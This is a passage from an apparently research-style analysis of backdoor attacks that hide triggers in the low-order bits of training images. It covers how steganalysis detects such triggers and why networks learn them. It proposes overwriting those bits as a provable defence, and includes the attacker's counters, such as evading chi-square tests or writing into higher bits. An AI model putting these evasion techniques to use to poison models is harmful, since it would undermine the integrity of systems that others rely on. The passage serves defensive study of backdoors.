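The levels in this attack are about eight apart, so it probably changes pixels more than text hidden in the lowest one or two bits would. People would therefore likely miss the text as well. But dithering pushes the error into fine patterns that the eye sees poorly, so the result may not apply to repeated text or a texture block of the same strength.

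*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested whether people could see another kind of hidden trigger. Twenty people, briefed on what triggers typically look like, had to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They did no better than guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time. The same procedure would work for low-order bits, preferably with the images enlarged and with some that contain flat areas.

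### What software can detect

Software can display the last bit plane in black and white, separately from the rest of the picture. In an overexposed sky where every value is 255, all the last bits are 1. Hidden text changes some of them to 0s, which stand out clearly in the display. Hidden text shows up the same way in the black background of an MNIST digit.

Detecting the change in a textured picture takes statistics. Powell explains in *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* that replacing last bits evens out the counts of neighbouring values. Suppose a picture contains 60 values of 138 and 100 of 139. Replacing the last bit can turn 138 into 139 and back, but never into 137 or 140. The total therefore stays at 160, and random message bits split it into roughly 80 of each. The same happens to every other such pair, such as 140 and 141.

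The chi-square test measures how far the counts are from an even split. For this pair in the original picture, the result is (60 − 80)²/80 + (100 − 80)²/80 = 10. Random bits give an average of 1 per pair, so a low total over all pairs is suspicious. According to Powell, the test works well on messages written into consecutive values, but a scattered message must fill nearly the whole plane for the test to work well. Some untouched pictures happen to have evenly split counts, which makes a short scattered message hard to recognise.

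The "Apple" trigger is consecutive and fills the plane, but its bits aren't random. Only 16 of the 40 bits in the word are 1s, so it would split the 160 values into about 96 and 64. A standard chi-square test might miss this, though a program could look for the same 60-to-40 split in every pair. Someone with access to the training set could more easily compare the last bit planes of different images, because the plane is identical in every poisoned CIFAR-10 image, whereas two unrelated photographs usually agree on only about half of their last bits.

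Sample-pair analysis finds shorter messages by comparing neighbouring pixels. In a natural picture, a step from 138 to 139 should be about as common as one from 139 to 140. Replacing the last bits upsets this balance. Neighbouring pixels often have equal values, and a pair of 138s can become 138 and 139. A pair can become 139 and 140 only if it starts as 138 or 139 followed by 140 or 141, and most of those combinations are larger steps, which are rarer. Steps of one up from an even value therefore become too common, and the size of the imbalance gives an estimate of the message's length.

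Powell reports that this method can detect messages that use as little as 3% to 5% of the last bits. In a CIFAR-10 image, that would be a text of 11 to 19 characters. The real limit for such a small picture must be higher, because 1,024 pixels give unreliable counts. But 200 characters fill about half of those bits. A longer text distorts the counts more, so an attacker who lengthens the text to make the backdoor easier to learn also makes the text easier to detect.

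### Hiding from the tests

The attacker can avoid evening out the pairs by adding or subtracting one at random wherever the last bit is wrong, so that 138 becomes either 137 or 139. Powell notes that this does not leave the obvious trace that replacement does. However, the last bits still spell out the same text, so comparing the bit planes of different images would reveal it.

An attacker can also adjust the picture before writing the message, shifting the counts of pairs of neighbouring pixels in the opposite direction to the shift the message will cause, so that writing it brings them back to normal. Powell tried this on 1,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. It defeated sample-pair analysis, but a similar test that counts groups of three neighbouring pixels found the message in almost every picture.

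Powell then developed an adjustment that hides the message from both tests, but it greatly reduces how long the message can be. On average, uncompressed colour pictures could hold only 0.17 message bits per colour value. At that rate, a CIFAR-10 image has room for about 65 characters, a third the length of the text that Li and colleagues' network took 300 epochs to learn.

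## Why a network can read so faint a pattern

A single pixel gives almost no evidence of a hidden trigger. Suppose the attacker writes a 1 into the last bit of a certain value. That value is then odd in every triggered picture, but it is also odd in about half of all clean ones, so finding it odd only doubles the odds that the trigger is present. Ten matching values multiply the odds by 1,024, and twenty multiply them by about a million. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 last bits. A clean image would match a random pattern in about 1,536 of them, give or take a few dozen, while a triggered image matches in all of them.

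The picture therefore contains more than enough evidence, but counting matches requires reading individual bits, and a neural network works with weighted sums of whole pixel values.

### A shift of half a level

Any pixel value can be written as 2*a* + *L*, where *L* is the last bit. If *L* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the value averages 2*a* + ½. The attacker replaces *L* with the trigger bit *b*, which changes the value by *b* − ½ on average. Over many pictures, values therefore rise by an average of half a level where the trigger has a 1 and fall by half a level where it has a 0. The average shift is one level if the trigger is in the second-lowest bit, two levels in the third and four levels in the fourth.

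A single neuron can detect this shift by correlation, without computing whether each value is odd or even. It needs a weight of +1 wherever the trigger has a 1 and −1 wherever it has a 0. With these weights, the trigger raises the neuron's total by half a level for every value it covers, or 1,536 levels for a full bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can fool a network that has no backdoor. If an attacker changes each of *n* values by ε, matching the sign of the neuron's weight for that value, the total grows by *n* × ε × the average size of the weights. A larger picture therefore gives a larger total, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. They called this "accidental steganography". In one example, they made the GoogLeNet network misclassify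 a photograph with changes the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

An adversarial-example attack calculates a change to fit the weights of a finished model, whereas backdoor training adjusts the weights to fit a pattern the attacker has already chosen. Without that training, the pattern would have very little effect, because random changes push a neuron's total up about as often as down.

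Correlation also suits the way networks learn. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly fluctuating ones. Fridovich-Keil measured the same bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021). A function that tells odd pixel values from even ones has to switch 255 times between 0 and 255, whereas correlation needs only a straight line. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), a network that can fit its data with a slowly varying function will do so.

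This makes correlation the likelier method, but it isn't direct evidence. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the bias is weaker in networks built from piecewise-linear functions, and the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues attacked is one of these. They left what happens inside the network to future work.

### A random pattern spread over the picture

Wang and colleagues calculated how faint a pattern a correlating neuron can detect. Their trigger adds +*m* or −*m* to each colour value in the picture, using a cryptographic random number generator to choose the sign, and clips the results to the range 0 to 255.

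The detector is a single neuron whose weights are the pattern itself. It multiplies each colour value by the corresponding element of the pattern, adds up the products and subtracts *m*²*M*/2, where *M* is the number of values the pattern covers. A positive score means the trigger is present.

In a clean picture, the products are as likely to be positive as negative, so the score averages −*m*²*M*/2. The trigger adds *m*² for each value, or *m*²*M* in total, which raises the average to +*m*²*M*/2. The picture's own content makes individual scores scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of *m*√(*MC*), where *C* is the average of the squared pixel values. Dividing the distance from zero by this scatter gives the detector's success rate:

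1 − Q((*m*/2)√(*M*/*C*))

Here Q(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than *z* standard deviations above its average. The same formula gives the share of clean pictures that the detector correctly passes, so 50% is no better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues assume that pixel values are independent of each other and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. *C* is then the square of the average, 127.5², plus the variance, 255²/12, which comes to 21,675. For a pattern that changes every value by one level (*m* = 1), the results are:

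| Image size | *M* | (*m*/2)√(*M*/*C*) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.19 | 57% |
| 224 by 224, colour | 150,528 | 1.32 | 91% |

The pattern's contribution grows in proportion to *M*, but the scatter grows only with its square root. Larger images therefore permit fainter triggers. To reach a success rate η, the pattern needs a strength of at least

*m* = 2Q⁻¹(1 − η)√(*C*/*M*)

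For η = 99.9%, this is about 16 levels in the small image and 2.3 in the large one. The large image is seven times as wide, so the pattern can be seven times as faint.

A trigger that replaces the lowest bit plane with a random pattern shifts pixel values by half a level on average. By the same formula, the detector would be right 54% of the time on the small image and 75% on the large one.

### What trained networks achieved

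Wang and colleagues tested their pattern as a universal attack on CIFAR-10, with dogs as the target class. They poisoned 5% of the whole training set, or 2,500 images, and trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs. A model without the backdoor had a clean accuracy of 89.5%. The second column of the table shows the formula's result for a pattern that covers the whole image.

| Strength *m* | Success rate by the formula | Measured attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
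|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 92.48% | 89.01% |
| 2 | 65% | 91.34% | 88.06% |
| 3 | 71% | 92.08% | 89.94% |
| 4 | 77% | 95.30% | 87.10% |
| 5 | 83% | 93.78% | 88.10% |
| 6 | 87% | 96.49% | 88.15% |

The network did far better than the simple detector, especially with the faintest pattern. Wang and colleagues calculate the attack success rate over the whole test set, including the dogs, but this can explain very little of the difference. Even if the model classified every dog correctly, its success rate on the other images at *m* = 1 would be 91.6%.

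The choice of random pattern hardly affects the attack success rate, which ranged from 95.30% to 97.63% on CIFAR-10 across five patterns at *m* = 4.

Results on Belgian traffic signs partly support the claim that larger images permit fainter triggers. With the signs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the attack success rate was 98.58% at *m* = 3, compared with 92.08% on CIFAR-10. At *m* = 2, it was 90.74% on the signs, whereas the formula gives about 99%. The simple detector is given the pattern, but the network had to learn it from only 228 poisoned images, which can be hard even when the pattern is easy to detect once known.

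### How a network removes the picture

Most of the scatter in the simple detector's score comes from the picture, and a trained network can remove much of it. Subtracting the average brightness reduces *C* from 21,675 to 5,419. This alone would raise the success rate at *m* = 1 from 57% to 65% on the small image and from 91% to 99.6% on the large one.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a filter that subtracts each pixel's surroundings removes most of the content. A fine random pattern largely survives, because its neighbouring elements are unrelated. The first layers of an image classifier consist of small filters that can learn this kind of subtraction. If the remaining picture content had a standard deviation of 10 levels (*C* = 100) and the pattern kept its full strength, the detector would be right 99.7% of the time on the small image at *m* = 1, and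 92% of the time with a half-level shift.

A theoretical result also supports the idea that training favours such patterns. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified classifier that chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of its inputs. They proved that, for one common loss function, the classifier responds most strongly to a trigger of a given size when the trigger lies in the direction in which the images vary least. The classifier has little other information there to compete with the trigger. They saw the same trend in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. Photographs vary much less in pixel-by-pixel contrast, where a fine random pattern lies, than in broad areas of light and dark.

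Flynn and colleagues also found that a stronger trigger in training can make the attack less successful. They kept the trigger's strength fixed at test time and varied it in the training images. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose, then fell. When the training trigger is very strong, the classifier can fit the poisoned images while giving the trigger only a small weight, which is too small for a fainter trigger to work at test time. A moderately faint training trigger forces the classifier to give the pattern more weight.

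Their success formula subtracts the evidence for the picture's true class from the trigger's contribution, because a backdoor has to outweigh that evidence as well as detect the pattern. Wang and colleagues' formula lacks this term.

### Repeated, mirrored and paired

Wang and colleagues used a simpler pattern in their experiments than in their basic calculation. To make it withstand blurring and flipping, they repeated each random element over a block of 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10, and 14 by 14 on the traffic signs, then mirrored the pattern from left to right.

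They calculate that repeating and mirroring the CIFAR-10 pattern also allows it to be about 5.7 times as faint. The calculation adds up the pattern over all the pixels that share an element, but leaves out the picture's own variation over those pixels. Under their assumption that the pixels are independent, including this variation cancels the gain.

The blocks probably also make the pattern easier for the network to learn. They reduce the number of random elements to learn by a large factor, and a block of equal values survives when later layers merge neighbouring pixels, whereas single-pixel noise tends to average out. Because the pattern is mirrored, it stays the same if the training software flips pictures at random, as it often does.

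Li and colleagues' text trigger had a different advantage, because their training set could contain the same picture with and without the text. Subtracting one copy from the other removes the picture. With 200 such pairs, a text in the lowest plane would shift the average difference at each pixel value by half a level up or down, with a random error of about 0.035 levels. Training doesn't subtract the copies, but their labels differ, and the altered bits are the only consistent clue to which label each copy has.

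### Networks that search for hidden messages

Researchers who train networks to detect steganography also use pairs of pictures, one with a hidden message and one without. In *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused*, Pibre, Pasquet and colleagues (2015) did this with 40,000 greyscale photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. They hid the messages with S-UNIWARD, which raises or lowers selected pixel values by one level, mostly in textured areas. A secret key determines the random numbers S-UNIWARD uses.

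When the program used the same key for every picture, the best network had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 8.66% for a network without any image filters of its own and 24.67% for an older method based on image statistics. When the key changed from picture to picture, the best network's error rate rose to 45.31%, close to guessing. With a single key, some pixels almost always changed and others never did, so the network could learn which pixels to check. A backdoor trigger that always writes the same bits in the same places is at least as regular as these changes.

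The network also worked on photographs from cameras not used in training, with an error of 5.16%. The older method's error on these was 48.29%, little better than guessing. The network had apparently learned the repeated pattern of changes rather than the peculiarities of the training photographs. A backdoored classifier must likewise recognise its trigger in new pictures.

Pibre and colleagues passed every picture through a fixed filter before giving it to the network. The filter's weights add up to zero, so it turns flat areas into zeros and leaves mainly fine detail. Without it, the networks learned much more slowly. Couchot, Couturier and Salomon (2016) also report in *Improving Blind Steganalysis in Spatial Domain* that such filtering greatly improves detection. An earlier network of theirs found messages with almost no errors, but they later attributed this to the same reuse of a key,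 which had happened by mistake.

These findings help to explain why Li and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 learned the text trigger, even though Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Stego Battlefield* that ordinary image-classification networks are poorly suited to detecting very weak hidden signals. A message detector usually has to recognise the traces of many different messages, whereas a backdoored classifier has to recognise only one trigger. Sun and colleagues tested eight current detectors and found near-perfect results on familiar kinds of data but poor results on unfamiliar ones. The attacker avoids the problem of unfamiliar data by using the same trigger in training and in the attack.

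A network can also learn such a pattern from few examples. In *StegGNN* (2026), a detector called SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of pictures to exceed 95% accuracy against a newer hiding method. Li and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 used a comparable number, 200 poisoned images, although the two tasks differ.

### Why longer texts are easier to learn

Longer messages are easier for these detectors to find. Couchot and colleagues cite a network that was right 57.33% of the time when the message used 0.1 bits per pixel and 80.24% at 0.4 bits. In *Cover-Parameterised Multichannel Hybrid Steganography* (2025), detection was close to chance for short messages, but the best network reached 82.69% for long ones.

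The averaging argument extends this to text triggers. One way to measure a trigger's total strength is to square the average shift of every value, add the squares and take the square root. For Wang and colleagues' pattern this equals *m*√*M*, which also appears in their formula.

A text of 200 characters puts 1,600 bits into the lowest bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image. Each bit contributes half a level, so the pattern's strength is √(1,600 × ¼), or 20. A text of 600 characters fills that plane and puts another 1,728 bits into the second-lowest, where each bit contributes a whole level. If the bits in the two planes are unrelated, the pattern's strength is √(3,072 × ¼ + 1,728), or about 50.

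During training, each poisoned picture pushes a neuron's weights slightly towards the pattern. The neuron's response to the trigger therefore grows at a rate proportional to the square of the pattern's strength, which makes it about six times as fast for the longer text. Li and colleagues' network learned the longer text about 27 times as fast, in 11 epochs instead of 300, so this simple model explains why learning was faster but not the full size of the difference.

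The same measure can be applied to the texture block used by Luo and colleagues, which covers 768 colour values:

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texture block, 1 bit deep | 14 | Failed |
| Text of 200 characters | 20 | Learned slowly |
| Texture block, 2 bits deep | 31 | Failed |
| Wang and colleagues' pattern, *m* = 1 | 48 | Worked |
| Text of 600 characters | 50 | Learned quickly |
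| Texture block, 3 bits deep | 63 | Worked |

The short text worked but the stronger two-bit block did not, so success depends on more than a pattern's strength. One likely reason the block failed is that it moves from picture to picture, so weights tied to particular positions don't line up with it.

Any trigger probably needs some minimum strength to work. *A4O* (2025) reports tests of three other kinds of trigger at decreasing strengths, in which attack success rates dropped sharply once the triggers were too faint. Wang and colleagues did not test any strength below one level, so their nearly constant results from one to six levels do not show the minimum for their pattern.

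## Overwriting the low-order bits

A network can learn a hidden text because the attacker writes the same bits into every poisoned picture. If a defender replaces the low-order bits of each incoming picture with fresh random ones, the text never reaches the network. Wang and colleagues propose this in one sentence while reviewing earlier attacks, but they don't test it. The main support for this defence is a short proof.

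### The procedure

The defender chooses a number of bits, *k*, and replaces every stored 8-bit colour value *v* with

2^*k* × ⌊*v* / 2^*k*⌋ + *r*

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The first term keeps the upper 8 − *k* bits of the value and sets the rest to 0. The second term, *r*, fills those lower bits with a whole number chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 2^*k* − 1. The software draws a new *r* for every value in every picture. The result is always between 0 and 255.

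Suppose a clean picture contains the value 138, or 10001010 in binary, and the attacker's text changes its last two bits to 01, making it 137, or 10001001. With *k* = 2, dividing either value by 4 and rounding down gives 34, and multiplying by 4 gives 136. Adding *r* then gives 136, 137, 138 or 139, each with a probability of one quarter, whether or not the picture carried the trigger.

The overwriting has to come before any resizing, because resizing mixes neighbouring values and can carry the trigger into higher bits. For example, halving an image's width and height can merge four neighbouring pixels with the values 136, 138, 136 and 138 into one pixel with their average, 137. If the attacker writes a 1 into each last bit, the values become 137, 139, 137 and 139, and the average is 138. Overwriting the last bit after resizing turns the clean pixel into 136 or 137 and the triggered one into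 138 or 139, so the trigger survives. The overwriting also has to come before normalising, which rescales the values before they enter the network, because normalising turns whole numbers into fractions.

The random numbers must not depend on the bits they replace. A program that seeds its random number generator with a number computed from the picture, to make its results repeatable, would let the old low-order bits influence the new ones. Taking the seed from the operating system avoids this.

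### Why no classifier can recover the trigger

Let *x* be a clean picture, T(*x*) the same picture with the trigger, and D the random overwriting. If the trigger changes only the lowest *k* bits, *x* and T(*x*) have identical upper bits. The overwritten picture depends only on those upper bits and on the new random numbers. D(*x*) and D(T(*x*)) therefore have the same probability distribution, and for any classifier *f* and target class *t*,

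P(*f*(D(T(*x*))) = *t*) = P(*f*(D(*x*)) = *t*)

After the defender overwrites the low-order bits, the attack success rate, averaged over the test images, equals the share of clean images from the same classes that the model puts in the target class when their bits are overwritten too. This share is usually small but not zero. If a ten-class model is right 92% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, the share is about 0.9%. It will be higher for classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs.

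The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so a larger network or longer training would not help the attacker. The proof also holds when the trigger differs from picture to picture. The texture block used by Luo and colleagues varies in position, but it changes only the four lowest bits, so overwriting those bits erases it wherever it is.

Researchers trying to stop people from hiding messages in pictures had a similar idea much earlier. *Image Sterilization to Prevent LSB-based Steganographic Transmission* (2010) describes several ways of placing a message in the low-order bits. One scatters it over the picture in an order generated from a password, and another uses the upper bits to choose suitable areas. The paper describes all of them as vulnerable to "sterilisation", its term for cleaning the picture. A defender who overwrites all the low-order bits does not need to know which ones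 hold the message.

The proof also applies to Ngo and colleagues' signature backdoor, in which a separate program checks the last bits for a digital signature. They describe their attack as impossible to prevent under standard assumptions, but they also assume that the attacker's pictures reach the program unprocessed. If the defender overwrites the last bits first, the chance of reproducing a particular 512-bit signature is 1 in 2^512. The order again matters, because if the attacker supplied the software that opens the pictures, that software could read the signature before the defender's code runs.

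An attacker might try to repair the damage with an error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that a message can be reconstructed after some of its bits have changed. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests using such codes to make signature backdoors less fragile. They would work against a defender who flipped only 10% of the last bits. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, each bit could still carry 0.53 bits of information, so the 3,072 last bits of a CIFAR-10 image could carry about 1,630, more than three times the length of the signature. But replacing each bit with a random one flips it half the time, and at that rate the bits carry no information about the original message, so an error-correcting code cannot recover it.

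### Defending without finding the trigger

The defender needs no examples of the trigger and does not have to know the target class, or even whether the model has a backdoor. Many other defences depend on working out what activates the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies how hard that is, mainly for language models. It argues that blocking triggers one at a time fails if the attacker can keep producing new ones, so the defender has to recover the rule by which the model recognises them.

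Kaneko proved that a defender can in principle learn the rule behind a backdoor planted through the labels of poisoned data. The backdoored model learned that rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training. But someone has to collect those examples, and Kaneko notes that access to the model's parameters does not provide them. The proof also does not cover signature backdoors like the one Ngo and colleagues built, because the attacker does not plant them through labels.

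Overwriting removes every possible trigger in the lowest *k* bits at once, but the backdoor remains in the model. If someone copies the model to a system that skips the overwriting, the trigger works again.

### How many bits to overwrite

The proof holds only if *k* is at least as large as the number of low-order bits the attacker used per value, which the defender usually doesn't know. The 500-character text that Li and colleagues hid in CIFAR-10 images fills the lowest bit plane and puts another 928 bits in the second, so overwriting only the lowest bit of each value would leave those 928 bits unchanged.

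How much this matters depends on the strength of the remaining pattern. The next table gives that strength in levels, using the measure from the averaging argument, the square root of the sum of the squared average shifts.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | No overwriting | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 500 characters | 41 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text of 600 characters | 50 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
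| Texture block, 4 bits deep | 128 | 127 | 124 | 111 | 0 |

With *k* = 1, the 500-character text keeps about three quarters of its strength. That is still stronger than the whole 200-character text, which had a strength of 20 and which a network learned, although slowly. A model trained on both planes might still respond to the second plane alone, or it might need both, and the calculation doesn't show which. Setting *k* = 1 may therefore leave the trigger working, while *k* = 2 is certain to erase this text.

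Overwriting the lowest three bits barely weakens the texture block, because most of its strength is in the fourth. The highest bit an attacker uses contributes more than all the lower ones together, so a defender who overwrites only the lower ones may achieve very little.

Choosing *k* = 4 overwrites every bit-replacement trigger within the four-bit limit that Li and colleagues set. If the classifier can't tolerate this much noise, the defender has to use a smaller *k*, and triggers that extend into higher bits will get through.

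The upper bits must also be identical with and without the trigger. An additive trigger can break this condition by changing a pixel by one level, since adding 1 to 127 (01111111) gives 128 (10000000) and changes all eight bits. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *I2I Backdoor* that reducing the input's bit depth did not stop an additive trigger of up to 15 levels.

### The cost in image quality and accuracy

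Overwriting the *k* lowest bits with random values distorts an image exactly as much as hiding a random message in them, so the peak signal-to-noise ratio falls from about 51 decibels at *k* = 1 to 32 at *k* = 4. Only the classifier's copy has to change, so people can still view the original.

A classifier may lose less accuracy than these figures suggest. *StegNet* (2018), a paper on hiding pictures inside other pictures, describes the least significant bits of an image as statistically similar to random data. If these bits were perfectly random in clean photographs and unrelated to the upper bits, overwriting them with random bits would leave the distribution of photographs unchanged, and average accuracy would stay the same.

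Real photographs come close to satisfying this assumption in the last bit, but less so in the third and fourth. It fails completely in flat areas. With *k* = 4, the black background of an MNIST digit becomes a speckle of values from 0 to 15, which does not occur in the training data of a network trained on clean digits.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much reducing colour depth lowers the output quality of a different kind of network, one that compresses and reconstructs pictures. They reported reconstruction quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio. Their backdoor is meant to ruin the reconstruction, so a low figure in the last column means the attack still works.

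| Bits kept per value | Bits removed | Quality, clean pictures | Quality, triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 30.97 dB | 3.46 dB |
| 7 | 1 | 30.88 dB | 3.51 dB |
| 4 | 4 | 27.37 dB | 5.65 dB |
| 3 | 5 | 22.08 dB | 12.86 dB |

Removing one bit caused almost no loss, while removing four caused a loss of 3.6 decibels. Most of this loss comes from damage to the input. Combining the error from zeroing four bits with the network's own error gives about 27.0 decibels, close to the measured 27.37. For five bits, the same calculation gives 22.4, and the measured value is 22.08. The trigger survived because Yu and colleagues put it into the picture's frequencies instead of its low-order bits.

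These figures probably overstate how much overwriting harms a classifier, which has to recognise the object, not reproduce every pixel. The defender still needs to measure classification accuracy, which is easy to do by running a clean test set through the model with and without overwriting. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 92%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a loss of one point would be detectable. The defender can repeat the test for each *k* and choose the largest one with an acceptable loss.

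The owner of the model can't assume that an untrusted provider built it to tolerate noise, so the test should report accuracy for each class separately. A drop in accuracy confined to stop signs could go unnoticed in an average over 43 classes of traffic sign.

### Random bits, zeros and rounding

Any replacement that doesn't depend on the old low-order bits erases the trigger, so the new bits don't have to be random. The simplest option is to set them all to zero. Another is to set them to the middle of their range, which for *k* = 4 means adding 8 to the value left by the upper bits. Both options make the clean and triggered pictures identical, and the model gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture.

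The table gives the mean squared error for each method, with the peak signal-to-noise ratio in brackets, assuming the old bits are random.

| Bits replaced | Random bits | Zeros | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 (51.1 dB) | 0.5 (51.1 dB) | 0.5 (51.1 dB) |
| 2 | 2.5 (44.2 dB) | 3.5 (42.7 dB) | 1.5 (46.4 dB) |
| 3 | 10.5 (37.9 dB) | 17.5 (35.7 dB) | 5.5 (40.7 dB) |
| 4 | 42.5 (31.8 dB) | 77.5 (29.2 dB) | 21.5 (34.8 dB) |

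Zeroing the bits causes the most error because it also darkens the picture, by 7.5 levels on average at *k* = 4. Setting them to the middle value causes about half as much error as randomising them. But zeroing leaves the black background of an MNIST digit unchanged, so it may be the better choice there.

The argument for random bits over zeros is that they resemble the low-order bits of an ordinary photograph. Zeroing the lowest four bits leaves only pixel values that are multiples of 16, which makes the picture unlike anything in the training set. An attacker who expects the defender to zero these bits can use the zeros as the trigger, so that the defence adds the trigger to every picture. A defender who tested the model only on unmodified pictures would not find out until the system was in use. Random bits make this attack much harder, because a model that responded to them would also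 respond to many clean photographs. The attack could still work on pictures with large flat areas, where random bits look out of place, which is another reason to test the model with the defence switched on.

Programs that reduce colour depth often round to the nearest level, which is a mistake here. The highest of the low-order bits decides whether a value rounds up or down, so the attacker's bit still affects the result. Suppose the texture code 0111 has changed a pixel value from 138 to 135. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 16 turns the clean 138 into 144 and the triggered 135 into 128. The trigger survives, and the difference grows from 3 to 16. Rounding down gives 128 in both cases.

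### Overwriting the training data

A defender who runs the training can also overwrite the low-order bits of the training images. If *k* is large enough, this prevents the network from learning the trigger. The false labels remain, so the poisoned images become ordinary mislabelled ones.

Li and colleagues tested a similar situation in their traffic-sign control, which had false labels but no text, and the labels alone did almost no harm. The damage is greater when the attacker poisons more images. When Luo and colleagues used a trigger too faint for the network to learn, false labels on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set reduced its clean accuracy by more than 13 points. Overwriting the low-order bits of the training data could leave a defender with a similar loss.

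Removing the low-order bits can also expose some of the false labels. If the training set contains the same picture with and without the trigger, as it can in the attack by Li and colleagues, setting the lowest *k* bits of both copies to zero makes them identical. A program can then search for identical pictures with different labels. An attacker can avoid this by leaving out the clean copies.

Overwriting the training pictures also teaches the network to ignore the low-order bits, so accuracy should fall less when the defender later overwrites incoming pictures. The software should draw new random bits each time it loads a picture during training, so that the network can't memorise a particular set. A customer who receives a finished model can overwrite only the pictures it will classify.

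### Experiments still missing

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that overwrites the low-order bits of triggered images and measures the attack success rate. Ngo and colleagues came close by putting the signature in the wrong place, which left accuracy the same as without the backdoor, but they did not randomise any bits. Luo and colleagues tested their attack against five defences, none of which was plain overwriting.

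An easy direct test would be to train a CIFAR-10 model with the backdoor of Li and colleagues, then measure clean accuracy and the attack success rate for each *k* from 0 to 4. For *k* of 2 or more, the proof already gives the attack success rate, so a higher measured rate would point to a programming mistake. The attack success rate for *k* = 1 and the loss of clean accuracy are still unknown.

### Adding noise to the whole picture

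Goldwasser and colleagues give a more general reason to neutralise backdoors without trying to detect them. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank buys a classifier for loan applications, and the trainer sells customers a way to guarantee approval by changing a few details, such as the least significant bits of the requested amount.

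Goldwasser and colleagues considered several remedies. The bank could demand a mathematical proof that the provider ran the training correctly, but this helps only when the provider contributes only computing power. The bank could also train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the researchers showed how to rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves it unchanged.

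Their third remedy adds random noise to the input. The user makes many copies of the input, adds different normally distributed noise to each, runs the model on all of them and averages the answers. For a model whose output lies between −1 and 1, they proved that the averaged output for two inputs *x* and *y* differs by at most

(*e*√2 / σ) × ‖*x* − *y*‖

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ‖*x* − *y*‖ is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. Like the proof for overwriting, this holds for any model, even one designed maliciously.

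Noise of this kind is an inefficient way to remove a trigger from the lowest bits. A text that fills the last bit plane of a CIFAR-10 image changes about 1,536 values by one level, a distance of 39. To guarantee that the output changes by no more than 0.25, the formula requires a σ of about 600 levels, although pixel values only go up to 255. A tighter calculation for normally distributed noise lowers this to about 125 levels, which would still obscure the image. Both figures are for the worst possible model, and much weaker noise might be enough to disrupt a real one. Overwriting the last bit plane erases the text completely, with a typical change of 0.7 levels.

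Averaging also takes many runs of the model, while overwriting needs only one. By the bound Goldwasser and colleagues use, getting within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence takes about 106,000 runs, and getting within 0.1 takes about 1,060.

In return, the user gets wider protection, because the noise limits the effect of any sufficiently small change, including an additive one. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention a version for binary inputs, in which the noise flips bits at random. Overwriting resembles an extreme form of this version, since it flips each of the lowest *k* bits with probability one half and leaves the rest unchanged.

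Stronger noise makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the average error grows by at most 2*L*σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of input values and *L* limits how quickly the correct answer can change with the input. They cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues as evidence that ordinary networks can remain accurate under similar noise. The protection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, so the user can safely add the noise before measuring accuracy, as with overwriting.

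Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the strength of the noise can prepare a larger change that survives it. Similarly, an attacker who knows *k* can write into a higher bit. If the defender overwrites two bits, the attacker can use the third, which changes values by four levels. If the defender overwrites four, the attacker has to use the fifth, which changes values by 16 levels, more than Li and colleagues thought people would overlook.

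## Faint triggers that overwriting does not remove

Overwriting the low bits erases a trigger only if the trigger leaves the upper bits unchanged. A faint trigger that adds or subtracts a single level often survives, even if the attacker didn't deliberately write into the upper bits, because the change can carry into them, as it does from 127 to 128.

### Why an additive pattern survives

Split a pixel value into a multiple of 2^*k* and a remainder from 0 to 2^*k* − 1, which is the part the low-order bits record. Suppose every remainder is equally likely, and the attacker adds *s* levels, with *s* no larger than 2^*k*. For exactly *s* of the 2^*k* possible remainders, the sum reaches the next multiple of 2^*k*. The upper bits therefore change with probability *s*/2^*k*, and when they do, the value they represent rises by 2^*k*. Overwriting then adds a random remainder, which has the same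 average with or without the trigger. The average shift that remains is

(*s* / 2^*k*) × 2^*k* = *s*

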